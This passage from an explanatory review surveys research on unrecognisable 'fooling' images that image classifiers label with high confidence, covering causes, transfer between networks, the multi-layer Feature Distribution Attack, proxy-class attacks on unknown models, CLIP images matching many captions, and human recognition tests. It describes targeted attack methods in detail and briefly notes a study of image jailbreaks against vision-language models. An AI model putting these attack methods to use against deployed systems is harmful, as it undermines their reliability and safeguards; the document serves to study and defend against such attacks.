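where $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. High confidence needs strong features (a large $\|h\|$) in a combination that matches one class (a $\cos\theta_k$ near 1). An unfamiliar image usually has weaker features in an unusual combination. In a simplified formula that Pearce and colleagues derive for evenly spaced classes, ten classes with $\|h\| = 10$ and a best match of 0.9 give 99.96% confidence. Halving the strength and lowering the match to 0.3 gives 46%.

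They also studied why confidence sometimes fails to flag unfamiliar images. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. On average, a score based on the softmax probabilities ranked an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one 88.4% of the time. They attributed at most 4.2 points of the shortfall to scores that grow beyond the training data, as in the theorem. The other 7.4 points came from *feature overlap*, where an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same final features as a training image, so no rule based only on those features can distinguish the two.

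Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern on eight datasets. As images became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the image. For a digit classifier, that guess is roughly 10% for each digit. The features shrank in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants increasingly determined the output. This also happened in networks with layer normalisation.

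Adversarial images were an exception. When Kang and colleagues used the gradient to alter MNIST digits, the features grew larger and the predictions moved further from the cautious guess. The researchers suggest that the optimisation makes the features line up better with the network's weights. The altered images were still recognisable digits. A search for a distal image also looks for inputs that line up with the weights, but it can choose from far more images.

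A search can also find images that random sampling would almost never hit. Pearce and colleagues shrank MNIST to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, sampled more than 100 million random patterns and kept those the classifier was most confident about. These patterns were noisy but had visible traces of the digits. The sample covered only about one in $10^{16}$ of the possible patterns, so this result does not rule out meaningless distal images. Pearce and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to adversarial inputs.

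### What the search exploits

Softmax may be one cause, because it must divide all the probability among the known classes. Classifiers commonly rely on the closed-set assumption that test images come from the same distribution as the training data (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Dividing the probability this way explains why some class comes first, but not why its confidence is high. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so the network could reject all ten. Its error rate on their random noise fell from 98.35% to 68%. Softmax therefore made the problem worse, but most of the errors remained without it.

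Nguyen and colleagues put more weight on the training objective. A classifier learns which class is most likely given an image, and nothing in its training requires it to learn how likely the image itself is. It only has to separate the classes, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence without looking like a starfish, as long as it has features that distinguish starfish from the other classes, such as orange on blue.

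The repeated motifs in the images suggest that AlexNet had not learned the overall structure of objects. If it had, it should have become less confident as more copies of one part were added, but it often became slightly more confident. Kang and colleagues found a similar case in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Adding speckled noise made it predict higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

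In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues found that such features can be extremely sparse. They blanked out 95% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs, keeping the ones that best preserved the network's confidence in its prediction. A ResNet-18 was 94.8% accurate on the remaining pixels, compared with 95.2% on full images, and its average confidence rose slightly. Four people who classified a sample of these images were right only 19% of the time. On ImageNet, the pixels sufficient for a confident prediction often lay outside the object, for example in the sky around a traffic light.

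Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remaining 5% of pixels. These networks were about 95% accurate on test images reduced in the same way, but only 51% accurate when the pixels were chosen at random. The sparse patterns therefore contain real information about the class, but some of it may have come from how the pixels were selected, since their positions can provide clues to the first network's prediction.

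Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many tiny effects add up in a nearly linear model, which is compatible with this explanation. Designers choose components such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and the same property lets a search raise a score steadily. But linearity can't be the whole cause, because a purely linear classifier made errors on 59.8% of the random noise samples, far fewer than the deep network did.

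### Which explanations predict transfer?

The ReLU theorem guarantees that some class will win along each ray, but neither it nor the softmax explanation gives a reason for that class to be the same in two networks. Both imply that a second model may be confident about a distal image, but not that it will classify the image as the target class.

Shared features give a reason, though perhaps only a partial one, to expect networks to agree. Carter and colleagues took the 5% of pixels selected for one ResNet-18 and tested other networks, trained on full images, on those pixels alone. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 25.8% and 29.2%, even for a second ResNet-18 that differed only in its random starting weights. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the drop suggests that each network relies largely on its own subset of the many useful patterns.

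The linear account predicts that adversarial images should transfer better without a norm bound. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same sizes as the 10,000-pixel classifier from the previous section, but the signs match on only 60% of the pixels. Static made on the first classifier moves the second one's score gap the right way on 60% of the pixels and the wrong way on 40%, so a fifth of the effect remains. With a bound of 8/255, the second classifier's gap is about 0.6 and its confidence is 65%. Without a bound, the gap is 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%.

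Goodfellow and colleagues propose that real networks share weights in roughly this sense, because each resembles the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. They tested this with adversarial digits made on a deep network. When a linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network. Both rates are far above the 11% expected from random choice among the nine wrong digits, and the linear classifier's higher rate fits the proposal. These were real digits with each pixel changed by up to 0.25, so the result extends to distal images only if the models keep agreeing much further from the data.

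## Do distal images made on one model fool another?

Distal images made on one network often fool another, but the success rate varies widely. In a 2020 experiment on ImageNet, the second network ranked the target class first for 6% to 66% of the images, depending mainly on what the attacker optimised on the first network. The similarity of the two networks also matters.

### The first transfer tests

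Nguyen and colleagues tested whether separately trained networks learn the same features for a class. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and data, differing only in their random starting weights. They then evolved CPPN images on each network and ran them through the other, using 1,000 images per network on ImageNet and 300 on MNIST. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), the two ImageNet networks gave the same top label to 62.8% of the images evolved on one network and 65.9% of those evolved on the other. For the MNIST networks, the figures were 43.3% and 48.7%. Random guessing would give 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on MNIST.

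On ImageNet, both networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for only about 6% of the images, compared with 27% on MNIST. The ImageNet figure is low partly because many images had not reached 99% even on the network they were evolved on. When the two networks agreed on a label, the one the image was evolved on was the more confident 97% of the time on ImageNet and 92% on MNIST. Each image therefore seems to combine a pattern that both networks respond to with details that suit only one of them.

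On MNIST, images evolved to be classified as 9, 6 or 2 fooled both networks most often, and separate runs of evolution produced similar designs for these digits. This suggests that the designs depended more on the training data than on the quirks of any one network.

Networks gave the same top label less often when their architectures differed. AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's top label on 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's on 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. Those rates are about a third of the rate for twins, even though all these networks were trained on ImageNet photographs.

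Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images to maximise the average confidence of three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, the last of which is a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%. Such an image must fool all three networks, because the average can't reach 90% if any one of them is below 70%. The median over all classes was 65.2%. An image with 100% confidence from two networks and 0% from the third would average 66.7%, so many of the images may have fooled AlexNet and CaffeNet but not GoogLeNet. The experiment didn't test transfer, because the search used all three networks' outputs, but it does show that averaging a few networks doesn't prevent distal images.

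### An attack designed to transfer

Those images transferred by accident, since the search only tried to raise confidence on the networks it could read. The *Feature Distribution Attack* aims for transfer by making an image resemble the target class inside the source model as well as at its output. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, introduced a version that works on one layer. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, by an overlapping team, extended it to several layers. The attack works as follows:

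1. Choose a layer $\ell$ of the source model. For an image $x$, this layer produces a list of numbers $f_\ell(x)$, its features.
2. Train a small auxiliary classifier on these features, leaving the source model unchanged. It learns to tell photographs of the target class $t$ from all other photographs, and it outputs the probability $p_\ell(t \mid x)$ that the features come from class $t$.
3. Compute the gradient of that probability for the pixels, and change the pixels to raise it.
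4. Do this for several layers at once, while also raising the source model's own confidence in class $t$.

The full objective is

$$\max_x \;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\left[\,p_\ell(t \mid x) + \eta\,\frac{\|f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(x_0)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x_0)\|_2}\right] + \gamma \log p_t(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers, $x_0$ is the starting image and $p_t(x)$ is the source model's confidence in the target class. The fraction is the feature-disruption term. It measures how far the layer's features have moved from their starting values, relative to their original size. The last term is the cross-entropy objective, which an ordinary output-layer attack uses on its own.

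Each component raised the targeted success rate of attacks on photographs within a norm bound of 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the victim. In the single-layer paper, an output-layer attack succeeded 2.9% of the time. Using the auxiliary classifiers alone gave 12.6%, and adding the disruption term gave 24.3%. The multi-layer paper used a different type of auxiliary classifier, and its single-layer attack had a success rate of 19.4%. Adding cross-entropy raised that to 40.3%, and using four layers instead of one raised it to 57.3%.

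Cross-entropy made a large difference even though its weight $\gamma$ was only 0.0001. Even when the source model's confidence in the target class is as low as 0.1%, the term subtracts just 0.0007, while the auxiliary probabilities can contribute up to 1. A likely explanation is that the auxiliary classifiers soon become nearly certain, so their probabilities can barely rise further and the smaller terms then guide the search. Inkawhich and colleagues found that without cross-entropy, an image could closely resemble the target class in the middle of the source model and then lose much of that resemblance in the last few layers.

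They chose the layers one at a time, starting with the single layer whose attacks transferred best on 200 held-out photographs and then adding the best next layer at each step. In ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of layers, the best single position was after block 12, and the next three were after blocks 7, 9 and 13. The best layers for a source model seem to be the same for every victim, so an attacker can choose them by testing attacks on another model.

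The attack takes more preparation than one that follows the output gradient. It needs a separate auxiliary classifier for every target class at every layer, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at four layers takes 4,000 classifiers. Each is small, with two convolutional layers and one final layer, but training them requires labelled photographs.

### The distal test

In the distal test by Inkawhich and colleagues, each attack ran for 200 steps on ResNet-50, starting from noise and without a norm bound. They averaged each result over 4,000 images with random target classes. The table gives the share of images for which the victim ranked the target class first or in its top five:

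| Attack on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121, first | DenseNet-121, top five | VGG16, first | VGG16, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 10.1% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| One inner layer + cross-entropy | 46.9% | 68.1% | 30.6% | 50.6% |
| Two inner layers + cross-entropy | 58.6% | 78.8% | 38.0% | 62.5% |
| Three inner layers + cross-entropy | 64.0% | 83.6% | 44.6% | 69.9% |
| Four inner layers + cross-entropy | 65.8% | 85.3% | 48.1% | 73.0% |

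Even the output-layer attack did far better than random guessing, which would put the target class in the top five 0.5% of the time. Adding the first inner layer helped most, and each further layer helped less. With 4,000 images, the sampling error on the highest rates is about plus or minus 1.5 percentage points, so the fourth layer's small gain on DenseNet-121 could be due to chance.

The VGG16 results probably better indicate how well the attack would work on an unknown model. The researchers chose the inner layers by testing which ones transferred best to DenseNet-121, so the attack was partly tuned to that network. They did this tuning with bounded attacks on photographs and did not use VGG16.

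The test used only one source model and two victims, all convolutional networks from 2014 to 2016. Its success rates depend only on rank, so they don't measure the victims' confidence.

The researchers also did not ask people what they saw in the images, although they published a few samples. Asking matters more here than for static optimised on the output alone, because this attack pushes features at several depths to resemble those of real photographs. Any images that came to look like the target class should not count as distal transfers.

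### How much does removing the bound help?

The same paper attacked photographs within the 16/255 bound, so it allows a rough comparison of bounded and unbounded attacks from ResNet-50. These are the targeted success rates:

| Attack and victim | Photograph, bound of 16/255 | Noise, no bound |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer, DenseNet-121 | 3.0% | 10.1% |
| Four inner layers + cross-entropy, DenseNet-121 | 57.3% | 65.8% |
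| Output layer, VGG16 | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Four inner layers + cross-entropy, VGG16 | 42.8% | 48.1% |

Changing the objective seems to matter much more than dropping the bound. On DenseNet-121, changing the objective adds about 55 percentage points with or without a bound, while dropping the bound adds only 7 to 9. On VGG16, the gains are about 42 points from changing the objective and 5 from dropping the bound.

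However, the two columns differ in more than the bound. The bounded attacks ran for 10 steps and the distal attacks for 200, and the output-layer attack used momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) only in the bounded test. The bounded attacks also started from photographs and the distal attacks from noise, so only the bounded attacks had to overcome evidence for an image's true class. Any of these differences could explain some or all of the small gain that appears to come from dropping the bound.

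The comparison may also underrate output-layer attacks. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50 to perturb photographs within the same 16/255 bound, but ran the attack for 300 steps. They also used momentum, randomly transformed the image before computing each gradient, and smoothed the gradient. With cross-entropy as the objective, the attack succeeded 40.5% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 9.6% on VGG16. When they changed only the objective, to raising the target class's raw score, those rates rose to 77.9% and 40.0%.

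That is the clearest evidence that the objective matters, since everything else stayed the same. It also means an attacker doesn't necessarily need the inner layers. For comparison, Springer and colleagues quote the Feature Distribution Attack's best published rates of 57.9% on DenseNet-121 and 43.5% on VGG16. They did not rerun that attack, and the test images and victim model versions may differ, so the comparison is rough. But the 10.1% in the distal test probably understates what a stronger output-layer attack could do from noise.

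One reason to prefer the raw score is that it can keep rising after the source model is 99.9% confident, when cross-entropy can barely improve. This further rise matters for transfer. In the linear example from the previous section, the second classifier's score gap was a fifth of the first's. If the attacker stops when the first classifier is 99% confident, its gap is 4.6, so the second classifier's gap is 0.92 and its confidence is only 71%. Continuing until every pixel was black or white made both classifiers almost certain.

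### Why one network's image works on another

If networks share features, an image that has the features of the target class inside the source model should have some of them inside the victim as well. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this by training auxiliary classifiers on the victims too. For each layer, they measured the *disruption*, which is how much the attack raised the probability that the layer's features came from the target class:

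$$\text{disruption}_\ell = p_\ell(t \mid x_{\text{attacked}}) - p_\ell(t \mid x_{\text{original}}).$$

The output-layer attack caused high disruption only in the last few layers of the source model and very little anywhere in the victim. The source model gave the chosen label, but the image had hardly any of the features that the victim uses to recognise the class. Single-layer attacks caused much more disruption in the middle of both networks. Using more layers extended the disruption to earlier and later layers, and cross-entropy increased it near the output. These measurements come from bounded attacks on photographs, so it is an assumption that distal images transfer for the same reason.

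Attacks transfer best when they target intermediate layers. When Inkawhich and colleagues attacked early layers, the victim model often gave a wrong label but rarely the one they wanted. They suggest that early layers have not yet formed clear class concepts, while the last layers adapt those concepts to the particular network. To check this, they compared each layer's auxiliary classifiers with the source model's final output, and found that the two began to agree much more closely just after the layer that gave the best transfer. Attacks on later layers therefore seem to fit the source model too closely.

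The choice of source model matters for a similar reason. In a test with ten target classes, single-layer attacks made on DenseNet-121 succeeded 34% of the time on average at the best layer, compared with 18% for ResNet-50 and 2.3% for VGG19. VGG19's inner features separated the classes less clearly, and its attacks disrupted the victims by at most about 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the other two. The distal results from ResNet-50 may therefore not hold for other source models, even convolutional networks of the same period.

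Models may also have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's label changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved in a straight line from MNIST digits towards adversarial versions of them and recorded where each model's label changed. In a test with two neural networks, the label from the network used to make the adversarial images changed after an average $L_2$ distance of 1.64, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart along the line. The researchers' attacks used changes of size 5, which go well past both boundaries. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions towards a digit of another class.

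Tramèr and colleagues then counted how many perpendicular directions an attacker could use. For an average digit, they found about 44 that fooled one fully connected network, of which 25 also fooled a second one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the first and only 2 of them also fooled the second, although random mixtures still fooled the second 63% of the time.

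These results explain why a second model makes *some* error on a perturbed digit. But distal transfer requires the second model to give the target class on an image far from any real one. The two models' decision boundaries could be close together near the digits and far apart elsewhere.

Some of the agreement comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted every digit towards the other class, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. This required no source model and left the digits readable. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. Any accurate model has to respond to the main differences between the classes, so moving an image along those differences affects many models. A distal image may work partly by exaggerating them.

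There is also a theorem about shared weaknesses, in Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. It assumes that a smooth generator produces all the images from random codes drawn from a bell curve. Suppose a change of size $s$ in the code moves the image by at most $Ls$, two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images, and no class is too common. Then the share of images for which one change of size $\eta$ or less alters both classifiers' labels is at least

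$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}-2\delta.$$

With $\eta = 3L$ and classifiers that disagree on 5% of images, this is about 89%. When the codes have many dimensions and the generator is smooth enough, $3L$ is small compared with the typical size of an image. Requiring the change to fool both classifiers instead of one lowers the bound only by the $2\delta$ at the end. However, Fawzi and colleagues prove only that such a change exists, not that an attacker could find it using one of the classifiers. The two new labels also don't have to match. The theorem concerns small changes to images from the generator, so it gives no guarantee for distal images.

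Adversarial images can fail to transfer even between accurate models that are easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial digits transferred between them. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every digit. In a 7 both pixels were positive or both negative, while in a 3 one was positive and the other negative. The quadratic model can identify the class by multiplying the two values, but the linear model cannot use this clue. Flipping the sign of the altered pixels now fooled the quadratic model without affecting the linear one, and the standard attack on the linear model no longer fooled the quadratic one. The example is artificial, but it shows that models trained on the same images can rely on different features, so an attack on one need not affect the other.

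### Slightly robust source models

If transfer depends on shared features, an attacker should choose a source model whose features many other models use. Springer and colleagues found that a small amount of adversarial training produces such a model. Adversarial training adds adversarial images to the training process so that the network learns to classify them correctly. The researchers took versions of ResNet-50 that had learned to resist changes up to different $L_2$ sizes, and used each as the source for 1,000 targeted attacks on photographs. These are the targeted success rates for the raw-score objective, all with the 16/255 bound:

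| ResNet-50 source | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Trained against changes of size 0.1 | 84.0% | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Trained against changes of size 1 | 67.0% | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A change of size 0.1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, moves each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 255-step brightness scale. Yet training the network that made the images against changes this small nearly doubled their success rate on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. CLIP was not trained to sort images into the ImageNet classes, but it chose the target class for about a quarter of the images from the network trained at size 1.

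To find out why, Springer and colleagues tested whether images with similar features in the source model also have similar features in the victim. They chose ten target photographs and altered 990 others so that each one's last-layer features in the source model were similar to those of a target. They then compared the two images' features in the victim using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, the average similarity was 0.33 in VGG16 and 0.07 in ViT. With the network trained at size 0.1, it rose to 0.53 in VGG16 and 0.20 in ViT, but with the one trained at size 5, it fell to 0.33 and 0.09.

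A little adversarial training probably stops the source model from relying on features that the smallest changes can flip, many of which other networks don't share. Attacks must then change features that other networks do use. Stronger training seems to make the attacks less effective on ordinary victims. Springer and colleagues suggest that the source model begins to ignore fragile features that these victims still depend on, so its attacks don't change them. Against victims that had undergone strong adversarial training, success kept rising as the source model became more robust, while images from an ordinary source did not transfer.

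None of these attacks started from noise, so it is unclear how much a slightly robust source model would help with distal images. Springer and colleagues note that robust networks tend to have gradients that are easier for people to interpret. An image made from noise on such a network might therefore transfer better partly because it begins to look like the target class, in which case it would no longer be distal.

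### Images that do not transfer

More recent evidence shows that an unrecognisable image can fool one network without fooling another. Borji's method pushes a photograph far from the original while the source model keeps the original label. Borji applied it to photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using ResNet-152 as the source model, and tested the resulting images on VGG-16. ResNet-152 kept the original label for every image, while VGG-16 kept it for 81% at the smallest distance tested, then 13%, 1% and 0% as the distance grew. Where VGG-16 scored 13%, it did slightly better (about 16%) on photographs with the same amount of random noise, so the optimisation had not helped it recognise the class. Borji also cites a 2025 study by Nie and colleagues, which found transfer rates below 5% for similar images on ImageNet.

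Transfer was much better on simpler data. On MNIST, a second network kept the label for at least 95% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the rate depended on which network made the images. At the largest distance, the other networks kept an average of 41% of their usual accuracy on images from ResNet-18, 21% on those from VGG-11 and 15% on those from a small vision transformer.

Borji's ImageNet result may differ so much from the 48% to 66% that Inkawhich and colleagues achieved because the two attacks have different objectives, even though both produce images far from any real photograph. Borji's search only has to preserve a label that the source model already gives. This is easier, and an image can do it using details that only the source model responds to. The Feature Distribution Attack starts from noise and has to build up features of a new class at several depths. This explanation is untested,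 because no one in these studies ran both objectives from the same starting images.

Little direct evidence exists for newer designs. Gupta and colleagues attacked their three networks, including ViT-B/16, separately and did not test whether the images transferred. A brief search of recent papers found no transfer test using images grown from noise on models released between 2023 and 2026, although one may exist. The nearest evidence on transformers comes from a bounded test by Springer and colleagues. ViT and CLIP almost never assigned photographs altered using an ordinary ResNet-50 to the target class. Distal images from an ordinary convolutional network may well fail to transfer to transformers too, unless removing the bound helps much more than it did between convolutional networks.

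## Do they work on models trained on other data, and on people?

The ImageNet networks in the transfer tests were all trained on the same photographs and the same list of classes. An attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know the victim's training data. The main tests of this case used photographs perturbed within a norm bound, so they are only indirect evidence about distal images. Those attacks often still worked, but much less well when the source model was trained on far fewer classes than the victim. People are harder to fool than any of these networks. They can often pick a fooling image's label from a short list of unrelated labels, but that is much easier than recognising the object.

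### Different training photographs

Inkawhich and colleagues built small datasets by merging related ImageNet classes. Two of them, A and B, have 15 classes each and share 10 class names but no photographs. For example, "bird" in A covers bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, while "bird" in B covers house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels. A third dataset, C, has 20 classes.

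The source model was a ResNet-50 and the victim was a DenseNet-121, and their training data varied across three settings. In the first, the two models trained on different photographs of mostly the same classes. In the second, the source trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the victim on 15 merged ones. In the third, the source trained on 15 or 20 classes and the victim on all 1,000. The table gives targeted success rates for an attack on the output layer and for the best version of the Feature Distribution Attack, which also works on the source model's inner layers. In the first row, included for comparison, both models trained on B.

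| Source trained on | Victim trained on | Output layer only | Feature Distribution Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (15 classes) | B (15 classes) | 21.4% | 78.5% |
| A (15 classes) | B (15 classes) | 11.7% | 63.1% |
| All 1,000 classes | B (15 classes) | 3.3% | 45.5% |
| A (15 classes) | All 1,000 classes | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| C (20 classes) | All 1,000 classes | 2.7% | 24.3% |

The stronger attack's success rate fell by about 15 percentage points when the two networks were trained on different photographs. In the opposite direction, from B to A, it fell by about 22 points, from 77.8% to 56.2%. Networks trained on different sets of birds evidently learn features that overlap a good deal. The output-layer attack's 11.7% success rate is only 5 points above the 6.7% expected if the victim chose among 15 labels at random.

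Using a source model with few classes lowered the success rate much more. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that a network with an easier task learns less detailed features, which are less useful to an attacker. Moving from 15 classes to 20 roughly doubled the success rate, although C may also have helped for other reasons, such as which classes it contains.

When the source model had 1,000 classes and the victim had 15, adding the source model's confidence to the objective lowered the attack's success rate from 45.5% to 36.3%. The same term had helped a great deal when both models had the same classes. Inkawhich and colleagues think that the boundaries between 1,000 narrow classes are of little use for attacking a model that divides the images into 15 broad ones.

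All these attacks changed each pixel value in a photograph by at most 16/255. Only the separate distal test had no such limit, and its models were trained on the same photographs and classes. The attack doesn't need to start from a photograph, so distal images may well transfer between datasets too, but these tests didn't measure how often.

### No classes in common

In 2021, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues also removed the shared classes in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*. An attacker who wants the label "spider" then can't simply raise the source model's spider score, because the source model has no spider class.

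Their solution is to find a *proxy class*, a class in the source model that the victim tends to confuse with the target. The attacker sends ordinary photographs from their own dataset to the victim, records the labels that come back, and arranges the results in a class correspondence matrix. Its entry for the source's class $i$ and the victim's class $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{photographs of class } i \text{ that the victim labels } j}{\text{all photographs of class } i \text{ sent to the victim}}.$$

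To attack target class $t$, the attacker looks for a class $i$ with a high $M_{it}$ and then runs a normal targeted attack towards class $i$ on the source model. For example, if the victim labels many insect photographs "spider", the attacker makes an image more insect-like and hopes the victim will label it "spider" too.

The matrix relies on the closed-set assumption, since a victim that could answer "none of these" would reveal much less. The attacker has to build it only once and needs only the victim's top labels. The patterns in it were similar across victim architectures and mostly intuitive, so an attacker might guess some of the pairs without any queries.

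The researchers built 30 broad classes from ImageNet and divided them between source and victim in two ways. The first split left related classes on both sides, such as house cats on one and big cats on the other. The second put all the dogs on the source's side and all the cats on the victim's. They attacked with a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as source models, again within a bound of 16/255. These are some of the targeted success rates, averaged over six victims:

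| Split | Target class | Proxy class | Output layer only | Feature Distribution Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| First | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| First | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| First | Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| First | Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Second | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Second | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% |

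All these pairs had strong entries in the matrix, yet several barely worked, so a high entry seems necessary but not sufficient. One possible reason is that the victim labels boat photographs "large vehicle" because of something the source model doesn't use to recognise boats.

The success rate also depended on the starting photograph. Attacks towards "snake" succeeded 84% of the time from photographs of monkeys but only 32% of the time from photographs of clothing. An attack that starts from noise would avoid this source of variation.

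In a larger test, the source models were trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the victims on the 365 scene types in Places365. The researchers chose 20 promising pairs, and the Feature Distribution Attack exceeded 30% targeted success on nine of them. The best pair without a shared class was "campsite" through the proxy "mountain tent", at 59.5%, while "hot spring" through "geyser" reached only 6.6%. The researchers built this matrix from the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. That is a lot of queries for an attack whose main advantage is needing few, although a smaller sample might have been enough.

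### One image for many captions

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so an attacker can design one image to match many captions at once. Freiberger and colleagues did this with the titles of ten paintings. Their noise-like image scored about 0.54 on each title, well above the score of the painting itself.

One image can match ten unrelated titles better than the paintings do because of how CLIP compares images with text. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores the pair by the angle between the two embeddings. Training brings matching pairs closer together, but photographs and captions still end up in separate regions, a separation researchers call the *modality gap*. A photograph therefore never gets very close to its caption, which leaves room for other images to get closer.

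A simple calculation shows how much room there could be. Suppose there are $n$ captions and every pair of captions has a similarity of $\rho$. An image whose embedding points in their average direction has a similarity to each of them of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

With ten targeted captions and $\rho = 0.3$, the score $s$ is 0.61, about twice what a matching photograph gets. A new caption with the same similarity $\rho$ to each of the ten would score $\rho/s$, or 0.49, although the attacker never aimed at it. With 25 captions, the two scores are 0.57 and 0.52. The calculation assumes that some image has the right embedding, and the search suggests that some images come at least fairly close.

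Freiberger and colleagues found that the effect spreads to captions that weren't used to make the image. The image they made without gradients, aimed at 25 ImageNet classes, scored about 0.30 on those classes and averaged about 0.27 on the other 975. It outscored 74% of the real photographs in those other classes. They then took the kinds of dog, vegetable, motor vehicle and musical instrument listed in a dictionary database and, for each group, made one image aimed at half of the terms. With a few exceptions, the images scored only slightly lower on the other half. These images started from a photograph and stayed within 15 brightness steps of it, so they were not distal.

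Blurring any part of the image made to match the paintings' titles lowered its scores by 0.1 to 0.2, so the matching information isn't divided into one patch per caption. The researchers describe such images as sensitive to cropping. CLIP gave the caption "random noise image" a score of only 0.24, less than half of what it gave each painting's title, so it didn't classify the image as noise.

Freiberger and colleagues made new images for each of the other models they attacked, including BLIP and SigLIP, so they didn't test whether one image transfers between models. Their closest test used an altered copy of CLIP, in which they moved the image and caption embeddings towards each other, closing half of the average gap. The image they had made from noise outscored 99.92% of the photographs in its 25 target classes on the original CLIP, but only 3.2% on the altered copy. A new image made on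 the altered copy outscored 63.2% there and 76.6% on the original. The drop to 3.2% supports their view that the gap makes the attack possible. It also shows how specific to one model such an image can be, since both versions computed the same embeddings before the shift.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that images optimised to draw harmful answers from chat models that take images rarely transferred to other such models unless the models were highly similar.

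### Can people guess the label?

If distal images work by imitating features of the target class, people might notice some of those features too. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with about 200 online participants per experiment. They told participants that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. The first three experiments used 48 patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved with CPPNs.

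In the first experiment, people saw each image with two labels, the machine's and one taken at random from the other images. Random labels are often easy to reject, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. The second experiment therefore used the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". In the third, people chose from all 48 labels. In the fourth, people saw eight images of evolved static and picked the one that best matched a given label.

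Zhou and Firestone's headline measure was the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than guessing would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and reported the average share of images on which people agreed with the machine:

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
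|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Eight images of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The third row shows why the choice of measure matters. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. If everyone guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and another 37% would get exactly one, so this measure would give 45% agreement. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the images. That includes a group who were asked only "What is this?" and did about as well as the group guessing the machine's answer.

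The 10.1% agreement is still about five times the rate expected from guessing, but it was uneven across images. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, while a few images, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", looked like the object named. For the typical image, the machine's label was people's ninth or tenth most common choice.

### Educated guesses

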